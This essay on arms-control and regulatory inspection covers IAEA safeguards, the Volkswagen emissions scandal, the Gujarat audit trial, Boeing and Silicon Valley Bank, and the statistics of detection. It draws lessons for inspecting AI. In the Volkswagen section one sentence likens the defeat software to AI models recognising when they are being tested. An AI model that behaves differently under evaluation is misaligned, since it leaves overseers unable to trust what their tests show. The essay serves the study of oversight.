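After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any place, person or document in Iraq. The government still tried to hide the programme. In June 1991, soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a base. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq denied any work on nuclear weapons until that October. Inspectors uncovered most of the programme through unannounced visits, records of Iraq's foreign purchases, and intelligence from other governments.

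They also used swipe samples. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. If the laboratory finds a particle enriched to 60% from a plant that is supposed to make 5% enriched fuel, the owner has to explain where it came from. The dust is very hard to clean up completely, but it can have an innocent origin, such as contaminated second-hand equipment. Iran gave that explanation for particles that inspectors found in 2003. Inspectors also learn little from swipes about a building they don't know exists.

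### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997. It is voluntary, as Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes, but it binds a state that has brought it into force. The older agreements mainly covered nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. Under the protocol, a state must also describe its uranium mines, research on making nuclear fuel, factories for centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site.

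Inspectors can ask to visit these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working, and they can take swipe samples during the visit. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to either list its secret buildings at Tuwaitha or leave them off a site plan that inspectors could check on foot. Baute thinks Iraq could not have done most of its secret work there if inspectors had had these powers.

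He is probably right about Tuwaitha, but a more careful government would have put the secret work somewhere else. The protocol makes that work harder to hide because a bomb programme needs a chain of activities. If it needs a uranium mine, a conversion plant, a centrifuge workshop, an enrichment plant and a weapons laboratory, and inspectors have an independent 20% chance of discovering each, they have a 67% chance of discovering at least one. They can also compare declarations. For example, a country that mines far more uranium than its reactors need will have to say where the rest went.

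By September 2021, 132 of the countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons had ratified the protocol, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. At the end of 2020, only 72 countries had received the agency's broader conclusion that it saw no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

Wider inspection rights don't help if a state refuses to honour them. In 1992 laboratory analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, and American satellite photographs showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked to visit both under an older power, the special inspection. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors had good evidence that the declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't determine how much plutonium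 was missing.

### Satellites and informants

The North Korean case depended on another government's satellites. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reviews 33 arms control treaties. All ten clauses against interfering with satellites and other national technical means, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-party agreements. A member of a larger treaty has usually made no specific promise to keep its activities visible to satellites.

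Satellites are good at finding new construction, but a roof can hide what happens inside. Inspectors in Iraq used photographs from American U-2 aircraft starting in 1991, and commercial satellite images became sharp enough to be useful at the end of 1999. Baute found that such pictures helped his team prepare inspections but were far from enough to establish whether nuclear work was going on.

People who worked in a programme can describe what happened inside its buildings. When Hussein Kamel, who had supervised Iraq's weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995, the government handed inspectors large quantities of documents before he could reveal their contents. But informants can also lie. An Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile factories for biological weapons. The United States presented his account to the Security Council in February 2003, and he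 later admitted he had made it up.

Even when a tip is truthful, inspectors can arrive too late. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old weapons programme told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. It took until January to arrange a safe visit, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The OPCW reported that inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

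### What a clean search is worth

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until IAEA and UN teams resumed work on 27 November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear programme in 247 inspections at 147 sites. He asked for more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later, and their own search teams found no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

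How much ElBaradei's report should have reassured a government depends on how suspicious the government was beforehand and how likely the inspectors were to find a programme if one existed.

If 20 of 100 countries have a secret programme and a search finds 60% of such programmes, inspectors will find 12 and miss 8. They will also find nothing in the 80 honest countries, so 88 countries will get a clean result, and 8 of those (9%) will be cheating. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a country is cheating from 20% to 9%.

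With *q* as the suspicion before the search and *d* as the detection probability, the suspicion after a clean result is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

| Suspicion before the search | After a clean search that finds 60% of programmes | After a clean search that finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 78% | 47% |

An official who was 90% sure in 2002 that Iraq had a secret programme could have accepted that the inspectors were honest and fairly competent, and still have been 78% sure after they reported finding no programme. If the official thought the inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding one, their report would have reduced that confidence only to 89%.

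More searches help only if they can find what earlier ones missed. A second, independent search with a 60% chance of success would reduce the 78% to 59%, and five in total would reduce it to about 8%. But if the first team missed a laboratory because it was underground, a second team with the same equipment would probably miss it too.

Suspicion of Iraq had some basis, since its government had lied to inspectors for years. Baute adds that by 1998 the IAEA had a consistent account of how Iraq's old programme had ended, but had published it in dry technical reports that few policymakers remembered by 2002. Other parts of the case were much weaker. American officials said that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for centrifuges and sought uranium from Niger. The inspectors concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets and that the documents about Niger were forgeries. Anyone who had become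 suspicious because of those claims should have gone back to a lower starting probability that Iraq was hiding a programme, then reduced it somewhat further because the inspectors had found nothing.

The outcome is weaker evidence for inspections than it looks, though Baute takes it as proof that they work. Incompetent inspectors would also have found no nuclear programme in a country that didn't have one. The discoveries of 1991 are better evidence of what his agency could do, although it had extraordinary powers at the time.

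### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 without an inspection system. Members are supposed to settle suspicions by consulting each other. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the convention therefore could not detect the secret Soviet programme, which defectors eventually exposed.

The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that also did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and American officials who suspected the truth couldn't prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the programme's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992, and Russia's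 president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme the same year.

The convention's members had by then asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to interviews and sampling inside laboratories, and reported in 1993 that some of them would be useful. Negotiators met 24 times between 1995 and 2001 to write a verification protocol. Under the 210-page draft, an international organisation would regularly visit declared facilities and investigate suspect ones.

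The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. It said the protocol would not improve compliance and would endanger American security and commercial secrets. The first objection was partly valid, since a government could leave a small weapons laboratory undeclared and make a permitted vaccine at the sites inspectors visited. But the draft also allowed investigations at suspect sites. A programme as large as the Soviet one would have had to evade these investigations for years, and some of its thousands of employees could have told inspectors where to go. Critics also thought the American decision was hard to reconcile with the country's warnings about biological weapons in Iraq and elsewhere.

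In December 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its subjects. They wanted it to finish before their next review conference, due by 2027, and preferably by the end of 2025. In 2026 the convention still had no working verification system. That February, five European governments accused Russia of killing the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Both conventions cover toxins, but according to the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny*, the governments took the case to the OPCW because only the chemical convention has a developed system for investigating violations.

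### Nuclear tests leave signals abroad

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a fermenter. It shakes the ground, and sometimes the air or the sea, thousands of kilometres away, and radioactive gas may leak out for weeks. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 therefore relies mainly on a worldwide network that needs no access to the test site. When complete, it will have 337 facilities, about 90% of which were working by 2023:

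- 170 seismic stations, which record vibrations in the ground
- 11 stations that listen for sound waves in the oceans
- 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air
- 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples

The methods complement each other. Seismic stations can locate an explosion and usually distinguish it from an earthquake, but they can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a very large blast of ordinary explosives. Detecting radioactive gas can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. When North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, the explosion was smaller than a kiloton and the network was only partly built. More than 20 seismic stations still detected it, and about two weeks later a station in northern Canada recorded traces of radioactive xenon.

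Every member receives the data, so a small country doesn't have to trust American intelligence. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about how many unexplained tremors inspectors should visit, and better instruments have since left far fewer tremors unexplained. The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of about one kiloton anywhere in the world. It often does better, but it could still miss a test with the force of a few tonnes of ordinary explosive.

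Inspectors could look for evidence of such a test on the ground, in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but only once the treaty is in force. By late 2023, it still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Once it is in force, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would still have to approve an inspection.

### The inspection nobody has requested

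The Chemical Weapons Convention makes it much easier to start an inspection. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours (Tucker, 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*), so a great power friendly to the inspected state can't block it alone. The inspectors have up to 84 hours at the site, under managed-access rules.

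No member had requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* reported in 2026 that members had still never used the procedure. In the two most prominent disputes of that year, governments chose milder procedures.

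One case concerned Sudan, whose army the United States accuses of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denies. In July 2026 the United States told the OPCW's executive council that inspectors must have immediate and unrestricted access, as The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026) reported. But the OPCW's staff can't act on their own initiative in such a case, and by late November members had only asked Sudan for clarification. Its director general, Sabrina Dallafior, complained that nobody had given her staff detailed information, according to The National's *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks* (2026). By then, American newspapers had published an account based on photographs, videos and messages from inside the alleged programme.

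The other was the Navalny case. The five European governments sent Russia a joint request for clarification on 5 March, and Russia replied eight days later. France sent another letter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

Tucker's three reasons for this reluctance still seem right: politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. A government may also worry that inspectors will find nothing. Marc-Michael Blum, a chemical weapons expert, told Meduza that the epibatidine had probably come from an ordinary laboratory, where staff could easily remove the traces before inspectors arrived. If inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding evidence there, finding none should barely change anyone's mind, but Russia could still present the result as an acquittal.

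Others think governments have been too cautious about requesting inspections. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection might have failed, but it would not have destroyed evidence.

The OPCW points out that it has investigated chemical attacks in other ways, including in Britain, Germany and Malaysia. These investigations can show which chemical poisoned somebody. They usually depend on an invitation from the country where the victims or samples are, so they don't get inspectors into a suspect laboratory in a country that wants to keep them out.

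Andersson Sundén and colleagues imagine an AI treaty under which unusual patterns in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no country would have to accuse another. They say that challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a powerful friend. This can't be the whole explanation for the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which nobody has challenged any country. But an automatic system would also spare governments from having to reveal their sources or take the blame for a search that found nothing.

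The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose monitors watch 1,000 sites, one of which is breaking the rules, using an alarm that always detects a violator but also goes off at 1% of honest sites. The alarm will trigger about 11 inspections, ten of them at honest sites. That may be tolerable if inspections are cheap and everyone regards them as routine. The method also requires something that can be measured from a distance, which a small chemical laboratory or a hidden data centre may not provide.

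### How researchers caught Volkswagen

Regulators can repeat the IAEA's mistake in Iraq of checking carefully where the violation doesn't show. For decades they measured car exhaust mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. It expected the cars to be fairly clean, because American limits were stricter than European ones, and hoped to use the results to press for cleaner diesels in Europe. The engineers put portable measuring equipment into two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove one of the Volkswagens, a Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

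They published the results in May 2014. On the road, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the other Volkswagen, a Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Yet both cars had passed in the laboratory of California's air regulator. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the portable equipment was unlikely to be at fault.

Three cars were too few to prove deliberate cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about half a million cars for repairs in December 2014. California's regulator tested repaired cars and found their emissions on the road were still too high. American authorities then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognise the official test, as some AI models can now recognise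 when they are being tested. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The engineers succeeded because they tested the cars on the road, which they could do without the company's permission or access to its software. Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test.

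## Choosing, paying and checking the inspector

Most private inspectors work for the company they inspect, unlike the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars on the road. The company chooses them, pays them and can replace them the following year, so an inspector who wants to be hired again has a reason to write a favourable report. How far this distorts reports depends on who selects the inspector, who pays, who checks the inspector's work and who sees the result. The best measurements of this distortion come from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

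### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

From the start, safeguards limited each audit team to 15 plants a year, required an audit firm to leave a plant after three years, and let the board take away the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

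Nobody trusted the results, and the board did little with them. Manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished, arguing that it was useless. In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the scheme and ordered the board to act on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

By then the board was already testing a different arrangement with four economists. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year trial at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. At 240 of them nothing changed. At the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, they changed four things:

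1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges could not audit such plants themselves, so they were not competing for the business.
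4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked some plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors. The researchers' estimates imply these rates:

| Pollution readings | Plant hired the auditor | Auditor assigned, paid from the fund and rechecked |
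|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the recheck | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The invented readings tended to fall just below the limit. For fine particles in chimney gas, auditors hired by the plants reported 7% of plants above the limit, while the rechecks found 59%. Almost three-quarters of these auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. A reading in that range lets a plant pass without being suspiciously low. Auditors also reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, perhaps because making up a number was cheaper than measuring.

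Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned. So the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. For oxygen-consuming waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 mg per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30 mg per litre. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the four economists' research network, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction.

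Nearly all of the drop in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This makes sense given how the board punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports made every plant more likely to be caught, but one slightly over the limit could expect only a letter or a citation.

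The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few plants that had hired their own auditors had extremely high readings, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of all readings, the estimated reduction in pollution fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were real because those plants had a record of violations.

The trial also can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests the bonus helped. The changes probably also depended on each other. Rechecks would probably catch an auditor who regularly invented readings, but a reputation for leniency would still bring in work if plants chose their auditors. Without rechecks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

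Gujarat adopted most of the package in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors at random, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them. According to 3ie, the non-profit organisation that helped fund the research, the new rules also provide for academic auditors to recheck the work. The plants pay the auditors again, but the fee is fixed. Random assignment and the fixed fee remove most of the conflict of interest without a public fund. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie gives results for the statewide scheme, and Duflo and colleagues warn that rechecking could weaken over time if the recheckers began to collude with the auditors.

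### Why more inspections changed little

The board also sends its own inspectors, who do not depend on the plants for work. At the same time as the audit trial, the four economists tested whether more of these visits would reduce pollution. J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes the trial, which covered 960 plants. A random half received at least one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. They averaged about three inspections a year, more than twice as many as the other half.

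In a 2018 paper with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported that compliance rose only slightly. They think the extra inspections had little effect because the plants were chosen at random, so inspectors found fewer extreme polluters than on visits that officials planned themselves. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year.

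If 20 visits are distributed at random among 100 plants, ten of them extreme polluters, an average of two visits will go to extreme polluters. Officials who know the area well enough to send six will reach three times as many. In the researchers' model of the Gujarat data, visits chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The board had poor information about which plants were polluting, so better monitoring would have helped it further.

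Random inspection makes more sense in arms control, where a cheat can plan around predictable visits. A textile plant with a bad boiler stays where it is, and local officials may have known about the boiler for years. But officials who choose which plants to visit can also be persuaded to stay away. A regulator could let its staff choose most visits and assign the rest by lottery, which would give every plant some chance of a visit and provide a check on the staff's judgement.

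Random inspections seem to have reduced workplace injuries in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in dangerous industries with 409 similar workplaces that the safety regulator had not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% after an inspection and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no loss of sales or jobs.

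The regulator chose companies to inspect at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to put together a comparison group of similar companies themselves. The U.S. Department of Labor rates the evidence as moderate for that reason, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

The same three researchers later studied a federal lottery in which both groups really were chosen at random. It covered 13,251 of the most hazardous American workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the inspection year and the next three, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study. At workplaces that inspectors visited, the reduction was 4%, or about 0.8 injuries per inspection. A visit cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 for each serious injury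 avoided.

The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The estimate may also be too low, because inspectors visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within the following three years. The effect is probably real but smaller than the California figures suggest, and the larger study gives the better estimate of its size.

### Who reports more violations

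Western clothing and electronics brands send private auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and blocked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits to find out what affected how many violations an auditor reported.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a member of the team had audited the factory before. Better-trained and more experienced teams reported more, as did teams with at least one woman.

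The finding about returning auditors suggests that inspectors don't improve by getting to know a site. Familiarity may make them less curious, or reluctant to embarrass managers they have come to like. General auditing experience had the opposite effect, so a brand could send experienced auditors who are new to the factory.

This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's because nobody assigned the auditors or the payment arrangements at random. A supplier that volunteers to pay may differ from one that doesn't. Nobody repeated the audits either, so a longer list of violations may reflect a stricter auditor rather than a more accurate one. But the payment result agrees with Gujarat's, and it comes from a different industry and many countries.

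### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief. In 2000 it paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

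Andersen employed people to check its auditors' work. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. The partners who dealt with Enron could overrule him, and after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen staff destroyed Enron documents in autumn 2001, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

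Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It limited the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of the managers. It also required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms. The act did not require this, and companies still pay their auditors.

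The act's biggest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms. The board visits the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and reads the files of selected audits. Listed companies provide most of its money through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't punish it for a critical report by taking its business elsewhere.

Some of the better evidence on whether these inspections work comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies listed on American exchanges need an auditor registered with the board, but for years China and several European countries did not let its inspectors in. In a 2016 article, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with those it could not inspect. The first group warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses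 in clients' financial controls, and had clients whose profits showed fewer signs of manipulation. All three differences suggest that inspections improve audits, though the measures are indirect and the countries that refused access may have differed in other ways.

The board's own results are less favorable to the firms. In 2023 its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39%. The board chooses many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how common the problem is across all audits. An audit with too little evidence may also still have reached the right conclusion.

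Inspected firms also have an incentive to learn which files the inspectors will ask for. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, another large accounting firm, obtained confidential lists of planned inspections from current and former employees of the board and used them to improve old audit files before inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The board had solved the problem of who pays the inspector, but its staff could still hope for a job at a firm they inspected.

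In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the law enacted that July left the board in place.

### Boeing's engineers as the regulator's representatives

Some of the people who check an aircraft for the government work for its manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises engineers at Boeing to approve parts of a design on its behalf. Before the 737 MAX entered service, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

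The 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off before crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that several employees authorised to represent the FAA knew of the test and had not reported it to the agency. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need.

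Boeing paid these engineers, and their managers were under pressure to deliver the aircraft on time. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The case for delegation is that the FAA can't easily do the work itself. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft better than a visiting official could. But the simulator test suggests that a lack of knowledge was not the main problem. The people who had the knowledge worked for a company that would have lost money from any delay.

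A law passed in 2020 gave the FAA more control over which company employees may act for it and prohibited their managers from interfering. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's authorised employees had become more independent, but that the company could still retaliate against them through their pay or the order of layoffs. In September 2025 the FAA began to let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some new aircraft again, in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks, so the agency can regularly check whether its inspectors find more faults than Boeing's employees do.

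### Silicon Valley Bank's examiners

Bank examiners are better protected than Andersen's auditors or Boeing's engineers, because banks can't dismiss them. Silicon Valley Bank still failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion.

A dedicated team at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Seven weeks after the bank failed, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official responsible for supervision, published a review along with previously confidential supervisory records. The bank had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

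Examiners had noticed many of the problems. In late 2021 they criticised the bank's plans for coping with sudden withdrawals but continued to rate its management as satisfactory until the following summer. In three successive yearly reviews they saw weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk but issued no formal finding. In August 2022 they lowered its rating and began to prepare an enforcement agreement, which was still unfinished when the bank collapsed seven months later.

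Barr blamed the bank's managers first, then the Federal Reserve itself. Its supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was, and when they found problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve had also relaxed its rules in 2019, which delayed stricter requirements.

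The examiners seem to have done better than the auditors in Gujarat, who wrote down false numbers. They recorded real problems, and their superiors could read about them. Confidentiality made the delay easier, because no depositor, investor or journalist could ask why so many findings remained open. But publishing the findings might have started the run earlier, so secrecy had a purpose. Some of the delay also looks worse in hindsight, since examiners criticise many banks that never fail. The review itself was not fully independent, because the Federal Reserve was judging itself, though Barr used staff who had not supervised the bank.

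### Combining knowledge with independence

Inspectors who know a place well can notice things a stranger would miss. The Gujarat board knew roughly where the worst polluters were, and Boeing's engineers knew about the simulator test. A newcomer to a large bank may need months to understand its accounts. But outsiders have less to lose by reporting what they find, and evidence from Gujarat and supply chains suggests that this makes a large difference to what they report.

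The usual compromise is to rotate inspectors, so that each stays long enough to learn the site but leaves before becoming too close to its managers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, normally moves the inspectors it stations at a power plant after no more than seven years. But rotation does little if the company chooses the replacement. Gujarat already required audit firms to leave a plant after three years, and plants replaced one lenient firm with another.

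Rotation has worked better where the company has no say in who inspects it next. In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this schedule to compare the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. Without the alternation, it would have been hard to tell whether a good rating reflected a sound bank or a lenient examiner. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. States with more lenient examiners, relative to the federal ones, also had more bank failures.

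Changing inspectors too often wastes what they have learned. Duflo and colleagues think assignments longer than a year may be better for company accounts, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. Rechecking loses less of this knowledge, since the regular inspector can stay while an outsider repeats a small random sample of the work. Rechecking could also suit the evaluators who now work inside AI companies.

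Checking an inspector's work is easiest when someone else can repeat the measurement. An engineer can return to a factory ten days later and measure the same chimney, and a regulator can base an auditor's pay on the difference between the two readings. But two honest examiners may disagree about whether a bank's plans for a crisis are good enough, and it may take years to find out which of them was right. Paying examiners to agree with a second opinion would reward them for guessing what their colleagues think. A second examiner can still check whether the first one looked at the right evidence and whether anyone followed up the problems.

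## Judging a discrepancy and responding to it

Silicon Valley Bank's examiners recorded serious problems long before it failed, but nobody made the bank fix them in time. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, saw the same danger in arms control. In January 1961, when negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, he published "After Detection – What?" in *Foreign Affairs*. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) quotes the article's main argument, which is that even if inspectors are very likely to detect a violation, a government will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

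Iklé had compared the possible reactions a year earlier in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and he doubted that most would work. Public anger fades quickly, and the injured country may care more about its other plans than about punishing a past violation. The injured country could restore the military balance that would have existed without the treaty, for example by building 50 missiles to match the violator's 50. But then the violator gains if nobody notices the cheating and is otherwise no worse off than it would have been without the treaty, so only certain detection would deter it.

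Iklé therefore thought the injured country had to do more than restore the balance, which meant accepting higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race. A violator may reasonably doubt that the injured country will do this.

Germany's disarmament after the First World War supports his argument. In 1920 the Allies threatened to occupy more German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands, according to a study by the National Institute for Public Policy (2018). In December 1924 Allied inspectors reported that Germany was rebuilding its general staff and training extra volunteers. The Allies still withdrew from part of the Rhineland in January 1926 and disbanded the inspection team a year later. Britain had a serious reason for restraint, since it feared that a long occupation would bring the communists to power, but Germany learned from the withdrawal that the Allies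 could detect a violation without responding to it.

### From an odd reading to a decision

Inspectors who get an odd result usually start by repeating the check. Suppose ten of 1,000 sites are breaking a rule, and a check catches 90% of violators but gives a false alarm at 5% of honest sites. The first round produces about 59 alarms, nine of them real. If inspectors repeat the check at those 59 sites and the errors are independent, about eight violators and two or three honest sites will fail again. A second failure therefore raises the chance that a site is breaking the rule from 15% to 77%.

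Inspectors then ask the owner for an explanation and enough access to test it. If the owner blames a leaking pipe, the inspectors ask to see it. After that, somebody has to judge whether the owner broke the rule, and somebody has to choose a response.

Disputes often go wrong because people mix up what inspectors observed, whether it breaks the rule, and what to do about it. A government that doesn't want to impose sanctions can say the evidence is weak. Roberts notes that America's partners must sometimes find it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishment.

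How strong the evidence must be depends on the response. Let *F* be the harm done by taking a step against an honest party, and *M* the harm done by failing to take it against a violator. The step is worth taking if the probability of a violation is higher than *F*/(*F* + *M*). A letter asking for an explanation does an honest party little harm. If *F* = 1 and *M* = 9, it is worth sending when the probability is above 10%. Leaving a useful treaty over a false charge does a lot of harm, so if *F* = 9 and *M* = 1, a government should be more than 90% sure before it withdraws.

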